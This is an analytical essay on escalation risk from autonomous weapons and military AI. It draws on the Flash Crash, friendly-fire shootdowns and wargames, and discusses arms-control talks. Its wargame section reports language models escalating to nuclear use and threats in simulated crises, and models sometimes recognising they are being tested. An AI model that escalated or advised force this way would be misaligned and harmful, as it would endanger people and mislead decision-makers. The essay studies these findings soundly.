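Militaries can also cap automatic responses. If software permits three rounds of replies and then waits for a person, an *r* of 1.5 produces about eight actions on average instead of an unlimited number. Crews already set rules for automated weapons in advance. On a ship with Aegis, according to Feldman and colleagues, a review board prepares packages of automated behaviour before each deployment, and the captain can then activate them. But if the eight actions are missile launches, they may still be enough to start a war that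 people then choose to continue.

The model may be too optimistic in other respects. It assumes a single initial mistake, but Scharre (2018) warns that the same failure can repeat across many autonomous weapons. If 50 drones with the same software misread the same glint, 50 chains begin at once, and the expected total at an *r* of 0.9 is 500. Commanders may also loosen their rules for opening fire as a crisis worsens, which would raise *r* just when a mistake is most dangerous.

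*AI and Autonomy in War*, by the American defence research organisation CNA, is more sceptical. It argues that common fears about military AI overlook the larger process in which armed forces use weapons, and it considers the actual risk low. In the model, the checks in that process would keep *r* small. But CNA describes the risk in terms of outcomes such as civilian casualties and friendly fire, which can occur without any response from a rival's machines.

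### The Flash Crash

On 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. Two federal regulators investigated and released their findings that September in the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010).

An investment firm wanted to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, futures that follow the S&P 500 share index, to protect its holdings. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* explains that the firm's program sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. High-frequency trading programs bought many of the contracts at first and then sold them aggressively. With few other buyers left, they passed contracts back and forth among themselves. This raised the volume, so the firm's program sold faster. For example, if 10,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, the program was set to sell 900 in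 the next. If the other programs then traded among themselves until the volume reached 30,000, it was set to sell 2,700, even though no new buyers had appeared.

By 2:45 p.m. the program had sold about 35,000 contracts, worth $1.9 billion, according to the official report quoted in Mother Jones' *What Caused the Flash Crash* (2010). At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders, but the exchange would not complete any (Institute for Financial Markets, 2011). More buyers came forward during the pause, and prices stabilised once trading resumed.

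CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, credits the pause with the recovery. It has an interest in saying so, but in slides presented that May, the SEC (2010), one of the two regulators, also dated the rebound to the pause.

The pause worked before anyone had found the cause. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that the firm's program kept selling until 2:51, when the market was already rising. The market could rise despite this selling because the other traders had changed their behaviour. But the pause covered only one contract and did not prevent a second shortage of buyers, in individual shares, that began at about the same time.

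Two armed forces have no equivalent of a financial exchange that can halt both sides at once. Every E-Mini trade went through one company's computers, which could stop everyone at the same instant, so no trader had to risk pausing first. A navy that stops firing cannot be sure that its enemy has stopped too, and it cannot freeze a missile in flight. Altmann and Sauer point out that world politics has no overarching authority to enforce shared rules, and Scharre told Rodriguez that there is no good way to call a timeout in a war. The sinking of a ship also cannot be undone afterwards, as an exchange can cancel mistaken trades. Before a crisis, governments could agree on a way to pause, though each would have to trust the other to use it.

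Comparing automated weapons to trading programs overstates the danger in one respect, because trading programs are built to trade with each other all day, whereas most weapons go years without firing. Altmann and Sauer give another civilian example, from 2011, in which two sellers' pricing programs raised the price of an out-of-print biology textbook on Amazon to $23.7 million. The price rose for weeks until one of the sellers stepped in. Automated systems can therefore escalate without being especially fast if nobody is watching them.

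### Shootdowns and false alarms

In 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot air defence system shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, according to the think tank CNAS (2017). BAKS, Germany's federal academy for security policy, counts Patriot among the older systems that can select and engage targets by themselves. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* blames the shootdowns on false confidence in how the system told friend from foe. Johnson, in *Delegating Strategic Decision-Making to Machines*, reports that Army investigators found that automation bias was a factor.

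A person supervising the machine may not catch its mistakes. In an experiment that Horowitz cites, people who monitored a task with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse than people without one. They missed events that the aid failed to flag, and they followed its advice even when it contradicted their training and other, fully reliable indicators. If officers made similar errors and stopped only 20% of the triggers in the chain model, the expected total at an *r* of 0.9 would be 3.6. Johnson notes that people made fewer errors of certain kinds after training on automation bias.

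The Patriot shootdowns are good evidence that a machine can make a fatal mistake and that its operators may fail to stop it. They do not show that such a mistake escalates, because the victims were on the Americans' side and no British battery fired back.

Enemies are less likely to believe that a mistake was an accident. In July 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. The Forge, an Australian military website, says that the ship's Aegis system misidentified the airliner as a fighter. The US Navy's investigation, however, found that Aegis had supplied accurate data and that the crew had misread them. The American government called the shootdown an accident, but Ayatollah Khomeini called it a massacre and urged Iranians to fight America. Iran's deep suspicion of American motives did not lead to a wider war, and within three weeks of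 the shootdown Iran accepted a ceasefire in its war with Iraq.

The Forge also describes an incident from February 2018 that looks much more like a chain of escalation. Israel shot down an Iranian drone that had entered its airspace from Syria, then struck the base that launched it. Syrian missiles brought down an Israeli F-16 during that strike, and Israel responded by attacking Syrian air defences and military positions near Damascus. The exchange continued until Russia intervened. This was not a flash war, because people chose the main steps, and they had time to listen to Russia.

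The usual example of a person stopping a machine's error is Stanislav Petrov's response to a false alarm in 1983. The Soviet warning system indicated five American missiles, and he reasoned that a real attack would involve many more. Suppose he initially thought an attack and a malfunction were equally likely. If only 1% of real attacks would begin with so few missiles, but half of malfunctions would show so few, the chance of a real attack falls to about 2%. A programmer could have written the same rule into the software, but only if she had anticipated the case.

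Petrov's case shows that human judgment can catch a false warning, but it is weak evidence of how two automated forces would react to each other. The warning system could not launch anything, and the false alarm did not set off an automatic American response. Rodriguez writes in the introduction to the Scharre interview that reporting an attack would almost certainly have triggered retaliation. That is probably too strong, because Petrov could not launch anything either, and his superiors would still have had to decide.

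Altmann and Sauer mention other such alarms, including one set off when someone accidentally fed training tapes into a warning system, and say that human reasoning led to restraint every time. People had ten to thirty minutes to check an alarm about ballistic missiles, and hours for one about bombers. This record is reassuring, but it covers few alarms. If officers had a 26% chance of getting each alarm wrong, they would still get ten in a row right about one time in twenty.

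### From a fast conventional war to nuclear weapons

An exchange between drones might end when the drones run out. It would be far more dangerous if fear of such a war changed how governments handle nuclear weapons, as Horowitz argued in "When Speed Kills" (2019) and again in his 2026 article. Governments may fear losing a conventional war too quickly to make a reasoned decision about nuclear weapons, and this fear can affect what they do even if it is mistaken. NTI's *Risky Business* reports him as saying that fighting at machine speed can bring a quicker defeat as well as a quicker victory.

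One response is to launch nuclear missiles on warning, before any enemy warhead has landed. Horowitz adds that time pressure pushes people towards quick intuition, which the psychologist Daniel Kahneman calls System 1, and away from slower reasoning, which he calls System 2. A leader under that pressure would therefore be less able to think through an ambiguous warning.

The other response is to authorize officers in advance to launch, which increases the number of people who could order a mistaken launch. If one leader has a 0.1% chance of doing so in a crisis, and 20 commanders each have the same independent chance, the chance that at least one of them does is about 2%. A fast conventional war would increase the risk, because jamming could cut off a commander whose government was still intact. Johnson saw no evidence that China had delegated launch authority in this way.

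A conventional attack could also hit nuclear forces directly. Horowitz warns that some countries' command systems may serve both conventional and nuclear forces. Suppose targeting software selects a radar because it guides air defence missiles, but the enemy also uses that radar to watch for a nuclear attack. The attacker only wants to protect its aircraft, but the defender sees an attempt to disable its nuclear warning system.

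Small drones may make it easier to attack nuclear sites. Altmann and Sauer think swarms could attack the sites' antennas, sensors and air intakes. They accept that an attacker might have little confidence in disarming its enemy this way, but they think even the possibility would make nuclear rivals more nervous and distrustful.

Several things have to go wrong for this to happen. A conventional war has to begin, one side has to fear sudden defeat enough to change its nuclear procedures, and a false warning or an isolated commander's mistake has to go uncaught. Horowitz and colleagues know of no accidental war, although accidents have often raised tensions. Governments also have strong reasons to keep control of their nuclear weapons, and Horowitz points out that their militaries want systems that work.

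### How automation could slow things down

Automation could also make this kind of escalation less likely. Horowitz and colleagues note that it has improved safety in airliners and nuclear power plants. In nuclear forces, it could process warnings sooner. It could also carry leaders' orders more reliably, including orders to hold fire, so that commanders have less reason to act alone.

Scharre told Rodriguez that AI might also make surprise attacks harder by letting countries see more of what their rivals are doing. Satellite images and other intelligence gave the United States a clear view of Russia's preparations before the 2022 invasion of Ukraine. Drones over the front have since made it difficult for either army to gather troops for an assault without being seen. A government that expects to see an attack coming has less reason to strike first out of fear. But visibility does less to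 stop a government that is determined to attack, and Russia invaded even though the United States had seen its preparations.

Altmann and Sauer report that some supporters of autonomous weapons say a machine could delay returning fire because it has no instinct for self-preservation. A navy could program a cheap drone to shoot only after the enemy had hit something, which would lower *r* but lose the navy a few drones. This is a reasonable answer to the story about the glint. It works less well when the drone is protecting a crewed ship, or when waiting would mean losing the whole swarm.

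The absence of a crew affects governments too. After Iran shot down an American Global Hawk drone in 2019, President Trump ordered a retaliatory strike but cancelled it less than an hour before it was due, and the United States used cyberattacks instead. The Forge accepts that losing a drone may provoke less retaliation than losing a pilot, as some wargames suggest, but argues that using drones also tempts governments to take more risks. Both effects could be real. If uncrewed aircraft doubled the number of incidents but lowered *r* from 0.9 to 0.5, the expected number of actions would still fall from 10 to 4 for each incident that would have occurred with crewed aircraft. If *r* fell only to 0.85, the expected number would rise to about 13.

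Better warning also depends on the people who supply the information, because a faster computer given false reports only processes them sooner. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a computer system called VRYAN to estimate the likelihood of a surprise American attack, using signs such as the amount of blood in American blood banks and the movements of senior leaders. According to Scharre, KGB agents were judged on how much information they brought in, so they filled the system with bogus reports.

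## What wargames and simulated crises have found

No two fully automated forces have faced each other in a crisis, so researchers have studied the problem with wargames. In a wargame, players take the roles of governments or commanders in an invented crisis, and their decisions shape what happens next. Some researchers now give these roles to language models. The results conflict, partly because each team automated something different, and no team ran the same crisis under all three conditions, with neither side, one side or both sides automated.

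### RAND's blockade game

RAND, an American research institute, ran a wargame for its report *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). In the scenario, China dominates East Asia, the United States, Japan and South Korea try to balance against it, and all sides have AI and autonomous systems. Yuna Wong, the report's first author, explains in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that her team wanted to know whether decisions at machine speed would make a conflict escalate at machine speed.

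The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese think tank, published an account of the moves. The United States began with a cyberattack that cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from the AI that advised its commanders. The attack did little harm because the carrier was too old-fashioned to depend on the AI. The Americans and Japanese then held a naval exercise near the disputed Senkaku Islands with their ships' missile defences set to fully autonomous, and China only watched.

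China's AI next directed a single destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The American players saw no point in this, and the blockade failed. China turned to submarine warfare and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship. When the Americans and Japanese sent forces to hunt the submarines, China shot down their uncrewed aircraft. The Americans and Japanese sank a Chinese submarine with people aboard, causing the first deaths, and Wong recalls that "it was a different game after that". China fired missiles at both fleets and declared victory after they withdrew with damage and casualties. The American players said they would have considered attacking China's carriers next.

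RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation, but the players' moves are better evidence that a machine's decisions are hard to interpret than that they come too fast. Blockades and submarine campaigns take days, and a slower AI that recommended the same strange blockade would have confused the Americans just as much. The players also readily destroyed uncrewed ships and aircraft, and this brought crewed ones into the fighting. A list of moves could easily miss the effects of speed within a single move, however.

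Players also changed how autonomous their weapons were to signal resolve. Like any commitment, the signal works only if the opponent notices and believes it. China's players blockaded a port after watching the exercise, so the signal did not deter them for long.

RAND found that crewed systems may deter better than uncrewed ones, which supports Leys's argument about American soldiers in South Korea. But it also found that replacing crewed systems with uncrewed ones may not look like a weaker commitment. Both findings could be true if an ally still felt protected while the enemy felt less afraid.

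According to the Sasakawa account, China left many decisions to AI but had people aboard its vessels, while the Americans and Japanese kept decisions with people and sent mostly machines. RAND considers the American and Japanese approach less likely to escalate, because people can hold back and losing a machine gives them less reason for revenge than losing a crew. But it left the Americans and Japanese reacting to China, which chose when to escalate.

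Both camps can cite this game, because automated decisions seem to have made the conflict worse, and the side that automated them kept the initiative. However, the two sides differed both in who made the decisions and in who was aboard, so the game cannot separate the effects of these two differences. Another group of players might also have ignored the lone destroyer.

### Not knowing the rival's AI

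In early 2023 researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies ran a more controlled experiment, which they describe in *Algorithmic Stability*. Each of the 29 players had at least ten years' experience in national security. They led the fictional Green State, which had promised to defend its small ally, Orange State, against Purple State. Both Green and Purple had nuclear weapons that could survive a first strike.

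CSIS randomly divided the players into two groups. One received an intelligence estimate of Purple's AI, which was about as good as Green's. The other learned that Purple had AI but not how good it was or how Purple used it. Everything else was the same. The players didn't know that Purple was following a script in which it escalated no matter what they did.

The first round was a diplomatic and military standoff in which each player chose three responses from a list of 24. In the second, Purple attacked an airfield and a naval base in Orange State, killing four of Green's military advisers. In the third, Purple struck targets across the region, including Green's early-warning radars, and threatened to use nuclear weapons. After each attack, players chose a military response and rated how far it might lead towards nuclear war on a scale from 1 to 6.

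The two groups did not differ significantly in their ratings of nuclear risk in either round, the overall severity of their first responses, or the parts of Purple's military network they chose to attack. But in the third round, players who did not know how Purple used AI chose significantly harsher conventional attacks. They argued that they should "escalate to de-escalate", striking harder to make up for what they did not know. Players who knew more preferred limited strikes that left Purple a way out.

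CSIS attributes the lack of a larger effect to the players treating the crisis as a dispute between human leaders and using diplomacy and intelligence to slow it down. Some players also reasoned that software trained on past crises would rarely predict war, because war is rare. This is more reassuring about a computer that advises a president than about a drone that must determine within a second whether a flash is a rocket.

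The experiment was too small to rule out an important effect on perceived risk. If the ratings had a standard deviation of one point, an experiment with 29 players would have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of slightly more than a point between the groups, but only about a 25% chance of detecting a difference of half a point. The players in each group also discussed the crisis together, so one persuasive person could have influenced many of the answers.

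The significant result could be a coincidence too. CSIS made at least six comparisons. If AI had no effect and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one result being significant at the usual 5% level would be about 26%.

CSIS argues that its results contradict the claim that AI creates a security dilemma. The results are evidence against the claim that a rival's AI is alarming in itself. But players who knew less about the rival attacked more harshly in the third round, as a security dilemma would predict. The experiment does not test the danger of a flash war, because people made all of Green's decisions and Purple followed a script.

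Players in a separate game about handling this kind of risk, run by CNAS and the Hoover Institution, concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt safety rules for uncrewed ships and aircraft even if China refused or cheated, Breaking Defense reported in 2024. This is an expert judgment rather than a measured result, but it fits the earlier chain model, in which one side's checks can stop a series of automatic replies.

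### A cautious machine against a human rival

*Artificial Instinct AI vs. Human Decisionmaking in a Simulated Taiwan Strait Conflict* (National Security Institute, 2024) describes a game at George Mason University in which a team playing China faced two versions of the American National Security Council, the president's main advisers on foreign and military policy. People ran one version and an AI ran the other. The China team backed down against the people, but when it faced the AI, it attacked Kinmen and Matsu, two groups of islands that Taiwan holds near the Chinese coast, to prepare for an invasion.

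The institute suggests that the human council seemed readier to fight, while the AI signalled that it aimed to minimise confrontation. The AI's caution seems to have invited an attack, whereas the usual fear is that a machine will be too aggressive. This casts doubt on the assumption that automation strengthens deterrence, but one pair of games cannot show that the machine was the cause. A human council that sent the same cautious signals might have fared no better. The AI also did not answer some of the questions it was asked, which suggests a simpler reason not to rely on it.

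### Language models as nuclear leaders

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) gave language models control of eight invented nations. Most of the five models escalated even when the scenario began without a conflict. They tended to build up their forces as in an arms race, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. These were early models, such as GPT-4, so the results are now mainly of historical interest.

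In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran a longer game with three newer models: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. In each game, two models led rival nuclear powers. Every pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On each turn, both models predicted the other's move, announced what they intended to do and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the one they had announced. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

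The models used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. In 76%, they threatened strategic nuclear strikes, such as attacks on the enemy's cities. No model chose any of the eight options that conceded something to the rival. The mildest action any of them took, returning to the starting position, made up about 7% of choices. Rivals de-escalated after only 25% of the 268 nuclear moves.

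These results count against the idea that two automated sides would deter each other, but the games in which a model played itself are less clear evidence. Claude against Claude ended in a knockout after seven turns. GPT-5.2 against GPT-5.2 lasted all 40 turns without either side using a nuclear weapon. Each pair had identical decision-makers, so equal automation did not determine whether the crisis stayed under control. The scenarios also differed, so the models may not explain the whole contrast.

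Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behavior more than any other model's. In scenarios without a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons 17% of the time and lost every game against another model. In scenarios with a deadline, it used them every time and won 75% of those games. The other models had learned to predict restraint from it. In one game, Claude was close to victory a turn before the deadline and treated GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as weakness. GPT-5.2 then won with a strategic nuclear threat.

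A deadline in Payne's games limited the length of the crisis, not the time for each decision, so this is poor evidence about the speed of war. Facing such a deadline is closer to the position of a government that thinks it must act before its rival gets too far ahead. Payne also accepts that he cannot fully separate the effect of deadlines from that of the scenarios that contained them.

Payne's simulation also included accidents. It occasionally replaced a model's action with a more violent one, and only the side that had the accident knew it was unintended. Models reached all-out nuclear war three times, twice by accident. In one of these accidents, GPT-5.2 had chosen nuclear strikes "strictly limited to military targets", and the simulation turned them into a full strategic attack. The accidents show how little room for error remains once a model has chosen an action nearly as extreme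 as all-out nuclear war. Payne set the accident rate himself, so the results don't measure how often real accidents happen.

### Model or game?

In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026), Dustin League and William Dawson of Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, report very different results from a small experiment. They put AI players in charge of two nuclear powers, Red and Blue, with a long-standing border dispute. The players carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. They avoided it again after League and Dawson gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons. The players used nuclear weapons only when Red had the explicit objective of settling the dispute on its own terms.

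League and Dawson suggest that the objective of the game, not the model's disposition, may cause the escalation. They are cautious because they ran each version only a few times. Their game also differed from Payne's in that their players could describe any move they liked, while his chose from a list.

Some of the models' reasoning in Payne's games supports their suggestion. Claude twice justified escalation by citing the scenario's statement that "this opportunity may not come again", which it may have taken as an instruction. Every game also ended with a winner, which could make a concession look like bad play. But the game's structure cannot be the whole explanation, because GPT-5.2 and Claude behaved very differently under the same rules.

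Another possible cause is the models' training text. League and Dawson cite Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie, who argue that writing on nuclear war contains far more about coercion than about calming a crisis. League and Dawson saw something similar in a set of Napoleonic wargames, where France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever happened earlier in the game. The model seemed to be repeating history instead of responding to the situation.

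They propose running a single model a few hundred times in one scenario, with and without a set objective, and with and without a list of moves. This would be cheap and would show which of the two changes matters, but not whether other models behave the same way. League and Dawson compare repeated runs of one model to weighing meat with the butcher's thumb on the scale, which gives a very precise wrong answer.

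### The autonomous-weapons dilemma

Cobben and colleagues tested models on single decisions instead of long crises. In their autonomous-weapons scenario, where each model played the defence minister, Grok 4.1 Fast chose rapid deployment and Claude Opus 4.5 chose verifiable limits.

The difference held across their 490 prisoner's dilemmas, which cover many subjects besides weapons. Claude Opus 4.5 chose the option best for both sides together 98% of the time, GPT-5.2 59%, Gemini 3 Flash 18% and Grok 4.1 Fast 2%. If one government followed Claude Opus 4.5's advice and its rival followed Grok's, both would hold back in at most 2% of these cases.

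Cobben and colleagues count rapid deployment as a failure. But in a prisoner's dilemma it is the better choice for each government, so a model that recommends it may be advising its own government well. Stag hunts are a fairer test, because a government that trusts its rival has good reason to hold back. Gemini 3 Flash chose the cooperative option in 85% of stag hunts, so it seems to have responded sensibly to the difference between the games. GPT-5.2 chose it in only 31%, although it was the most restrained player in Payne's games without deadlines.

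A model's restraint in one test is therefore a poor guide to its behaviour in another. Researchers may also be unable to repeat a test later. The developers of Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro withdrew both models before Cobben and colleagues could check how consistent their answers were.

### What people bring to a game

It is also unclear how well language models stand in for people. In one experiment, 107 national security experts and a set of language models responded to the same fictional US-China crisis. The two groups' choices agreed considerably, but Payne describes the models as significantly more aggressive and highly sensitive to how the scenario was framed. An essay in War on the Rocks argues that wargame data are fundamentally human, because players bring professional beliefs and attitudes to risk that they might never mention in an interview. On this view, a game between two models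 is evidence about the models but reveals very little about how governments would behave.

Games with human players have their own distortions. Players' mistakes don't kill anyone, and League and Dawson note that games strongly bias players towards action. A real government can do nothing for a week, but a player who has given up a day to attend will probably want to make a move. This could make any crisis look more dangerous than it is, whether or not the forces are automated.

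A model might also behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. Cobben and colleagues had another model look for signs of this in the written reasoning of ten models, and it found them in 0.34% of cases on average. This is mildly reassuring, although this reasoning may leave out some of what affects a model's answer.

The games differ most from real military use in the role they give the models. Payne says no one proposes that language models should make nuclear decisions, and no state is known to have put one in charge of a crisis. The Pentagon has reportedly used Claude for a different task, suggesting targets. A model that recommends nuclear strikes in Payne's game might influence a tired official who asks it for advice, but an official could also reject the advice or never ask for it. These models also differ from the software in an air-defence gun, which follows much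 narrower rules and reacts in a fraction of a second.

### A direct test of matching

A direct test would run the same crisis, with the same forces, objectives and information, under three conditions: neither side automated, one side automated, and both sides automated. On a side without automation, a person would approve each use of force. On an automated side, people would set rules before the crisis, and software would apply them without waiting for approval.

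The test would need all three conditions because there are two separate questions about matching. A government with an automated rival needs to know whether it is safer to match that rival or to keep human approval. Two governments considering an agreement need to know whether they would both be safer without automation. Suppose the games ended in war at these invented rates:

| How the war began | Neither side automated | One side automated | Both sides automated |
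|---|---|---|---|
| A deliberate attack | 10% | 30% | 10% |
| An accident | 1% | 5% | 15% |
| Either | 11% | 35% | 25% |

Matching would then reduce the risk of war from 35% to 25%, so a government with an automated rival would be right to automate too. But the risk would be only 11% if neither government automated. Whether matching appears to prevent war or cause it therefore depends on whether it is compared with one government automating or with neither doing so.

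Researchers would have to record deliberate attacks and accidents separately, since matching may reduce one and increase the other. They could insert the same false alarm at the same point in every game and count the replies. This would give a rough estimate of *r* in the chain model, the number of further actions each action triggers. They should also automate the stronger side in some games and the weaker side in others, in case this changes the effect.

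*An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence* (Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues, 2020) is a small precedent for varying automation in this way. The researchers changed the rules of a commercial tabletop wargame so that players could use remotely operated or fully autonomous combat vehicles. The battles involved companies of soldiers, not governments deciding whether to go to war.

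The main obstacle is the number of games required. Researchers would need about 120 games in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 11% and 25%, and about 330 to have the same chance of detecting the difference between 35% and 25%. Three conditions with 330 games each and two players per game would take almost 2,000 players, about 70 times as many as CSIS had.

When both sides are automated, people need only write the rules, and a computer can play each pair of rules hundreds of times with different accidents. The other two conditions need people to make decisions during the crisis. Language models could replace some of these people, but only after researchers show that the models and people make similar choices in the same game.

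## Agreements and technical limits short of full automation

Rivals could stop at partial automation if neither expected to lose much by stopping. Agreements and design choices can help by making a first strike less rewarding, easing the fear that the other side has secretly removed human approval, or shortening the chain of automatic replies after an accident. Diplomats have worked mostly on a treaty about autonomous weapons, which would help mainly with accidents.

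### The Geneva conference

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons is a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as mines, incendiaries and blinding lasers. Its 128 member countries decide by consensus, so a single objection can stop a new protocol. At a review conference in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026, most members wanted to start negotiating binding rules on autonomous weapons, but the conference did not agree to do so.

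Support for negotiations had grown beforehand. In its 2025 resolution *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the UN General Assembly asked the members only to finish a set of draft elements "with a view to future negotiations". The resolution won 156 votes in committee, according to Stop Killer Robots (2025), a coalition of campaign groups. An expert group then adopted a report containing the elements on 4 September 2026, according to a transcript of its chair's remarks to a preparatory meeting (United Nations, 2026).

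On 29 October the same committee went further and called on the members to negotiate. The vote was 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report based on the official documents. The United States and Russia voted against, as did Israel, Belarus and North Korea, and China abstained, so none of the three powers whose rivalry matters most to the race supported the call.

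Governments brought very different plans to Geneva, which 日本時事新聞 compares with the decision they eventually took:

| Proposal or decision | What the experts would write | Deadline | Meetings |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A non-binding text | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 days a year |
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | A new protocol | Draft by the 2027 meeting of members | 25 days in 2027 |
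| Another proposal before the conference | A new protocol | Draft by the 2028 meeting | 15 days a year |
| Decision adopted | A text whose legal status remains open | Report by the 2028 meeting | 10 days a year |

American officials argued that governments could revise a non-binding text as technology changed and apply it without waiting for ratification. They also said that autonomy, used well, can reduce the danger to civilians, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. In 2024 the United States had told the UN that humanitarian law "already provides the applicable framework". The point about revision is sound, since weapons software can change every few months. But a government can abandon a non-binding text whenever it likes, so a rival would have less reason to believe that human approval will last.

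Khaama Press, citing Reuters, reports that around 100 countries support binding rules and that the United States, Russia and Israel oppose them. *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026), an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, says that advocacy groups blamed Russia for most of the obstruction, and that Russia and the United States both want fewer limits on developing autonomous weapons. Ukraine supported a protocol or was at least open to one, according to the Ukrainian news site LB.ua, citing The Guardian. This is surprising because Ukraine already has a drone that seems to choose its own targets.

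News accounts differ on what the conference agreed. The Associated Press says that countries will "elaborate" on a possible accord, which sounds like more discussion. *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), an AFP report in The New Indian Express, quotes the conference president, Julien Thöni, as saying that countries agreed to launch the "elaboration of an international instrument", which means drafting one. He said some countries had objected to the word "negotiate". *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reproduces a Swiss government statement that also describes a mandate to begin drafting.

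The adopted text, as 日本時事新聞 reports it, supports Thöni's reading. The experts previously had to agree only on the elements of an instrument, but now they must write the instrument itself and recommend whether it should become a binding protocol. They have twenty days of meetings over two years, and the seven countries wanted more than that for 2027 alone. They must decide by consensus, so Russia or the United States can block the recommendation in 2028, just as either could block negotiations in 2026.

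### What a treaty would change

The experts' September report gives some idea of what the instrument might contain. It covers weapons that can identify, select and attack a target without an operator's intervention, but not attacks in which a person has already chosen the specific target and the timing. It would probably not cover a Ukrainian drone that keeps following a chosen vehicle after jamming cuts its radio link. The report recommends that commanders limit the types of target an autonomous weapon can attack, and where and for how long it operates, and that they be able to stop or disable it where feasible.

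These limits could shorten an accidental chain. In the chain model with an *r* of 0.9, ruling out half the automatic replies would cut the expected total from 10 actions to 1.8. In Leys's scenario, a ten-day limit would also have disarmed the American submersibles before the ceasefire they later broke. But a rival could not see whether the limits were in force, and the limits would not protect forces that an enemy can destroy in a first strike.

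The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, complained that the experts had mostly restated general principles. It wants a treaty to ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose behaviour users cannot predict. The first ban might save many lives without affecting the race much, because ships, aircraft and missile launchers would still be legal targets. The second ban comes closer to addressing flash war, but it would have to cover how weapons behave against each other, because two drones that each pass every test alone could still react unpredictably to one another.

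Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could also negotiate outside the UN process. WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026) reports that countries frustrated by slow UN talks on landmines did this when they wrote the Ottawa Convention. The United States never ratified it, but over time it stopped deploying landmines and reduced its stockpiles. A treaty on autonomous weapons might similarly influence countries that don't join. However, the people who most want automation fear that a country with slower decisions would lose a war within days, and few people thought that about a country without landmines.

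### Checking for human approval

Inspecting a drone cannot show whether it will wait for human approval before attacking, because its owner can change the software afterwards. Watching it attack may not show this either. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) notes that public information does not always establish how far people were involved in a particular attack. Reaction times can expose automation, because if a ship returns fire within a third of a second, nobody had time to approve it. But a thirty-second delay doesn't prove that an officer approved the shot, since software can also be set to wait.

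Engagement logs could provide better evidence. For each shot, the weapon would record what its sensors detected, who approved the attack and when. It could seal each entry with a code that would no longer match if anyone edited the entry. Inspectors could ask to see a random sample. If a force had fired 1,000 shots, 5% of them without approval, a sample of 60 would include at least one unapproved shot about 95% of the time.

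But a log can show only that somebody pressed a button, not that they looked at the target first, and a government that wanted to cheat could write software to press it. A military would also be reluctant to show a rival how well its sensors work. In peacetime there would be few real shots to examine, so logs would do little to reassure governments about what a rival will do in the next war. They would be more useful after an incident, when a government wants to prove that its weapon malfunctioned.

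Inspectors could also look at procedures by reading standing orders, watching exercises and counting operators. A military can copy software for almost nothing, but it has to pay and train people. Suppose a force has 50 operators and practises making 10,000 drone attacks an hour. Each operator would have at most 18 seconds per attack, so an inspector could conclude that human approval means little. Finding 500 operators would be more encouraging, because a military that meant to remove human approval would have little reason to employ them. Inspectors still could not be sure that the operators would keep their role once the force started losing.

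Limits on hardware restrict what a weapon could do if nobody controlled it, whatever software it runs. A gun with a range of two kilometres, for example, cannot destroy a distant airfield. Rivals might agree to keep large attack drones a certain distance from a border, and satellites could monitor the runways and hangars. This would make a surprise attack less rewarding and hidden automation less frightening.

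The method works best for ships and large aircraft. Small drones are easy to hide, as Ukraine showed when it launched its June 2025 attack on Russian bombers from lorries inside Russia. A limit that covered such drones would also have to cover many civilian machines. Hardware limits also take away weapons that people control, so a military that only wants to reassure its rival about software would give up more than it needs to.

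### Promises, encounters and hotlines

In Lima in 2024, Biden and Xi made a statement on human control of nuclear weapons, but it has no inspections or penalties and does not define control. It also does not cover software that warns of attacks or suggests targets. The statement may still help two governments that already want people to make launch decisions because, as in a stag hunt, neither gains by breaking a promise that it expects the other to keep. But it does not protect either side's launchers, so it cannot remove the pressure to launch quickly.

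The United States presented the Political Declaration on military AI in The Hague in February 2023. Breaking Defense (2023) describes it as a set of non-binding principles, based on Pentagon policies, for all military uses of AI, not only autonomous weapons. This breadth is useful because software that recommends a target from an outdated database can cause a disaster even when a person approves the strike. More than fifty governments had endorsed the declaration by the end of 2024, but China and Russia had not. The declaration may lead America's allies to test their weapons more carefully, which would make an accidental first shot rarer, but it can do little about fear between rivals when only one of them has signed.

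Michael Horowitz has proposed an Autonomous Incidents Agreement, modelled on a 1972 agreement between the American and Soviet navies. After several collisions and near misses, the two navies promised not to simulate attacks on each other's ships and to signal dangerous manoeuvres, but they did not have to give up any ships. A similar agreement could set rules for how close autonomous ships and aircraft may approach, how they signal and when they turn away.

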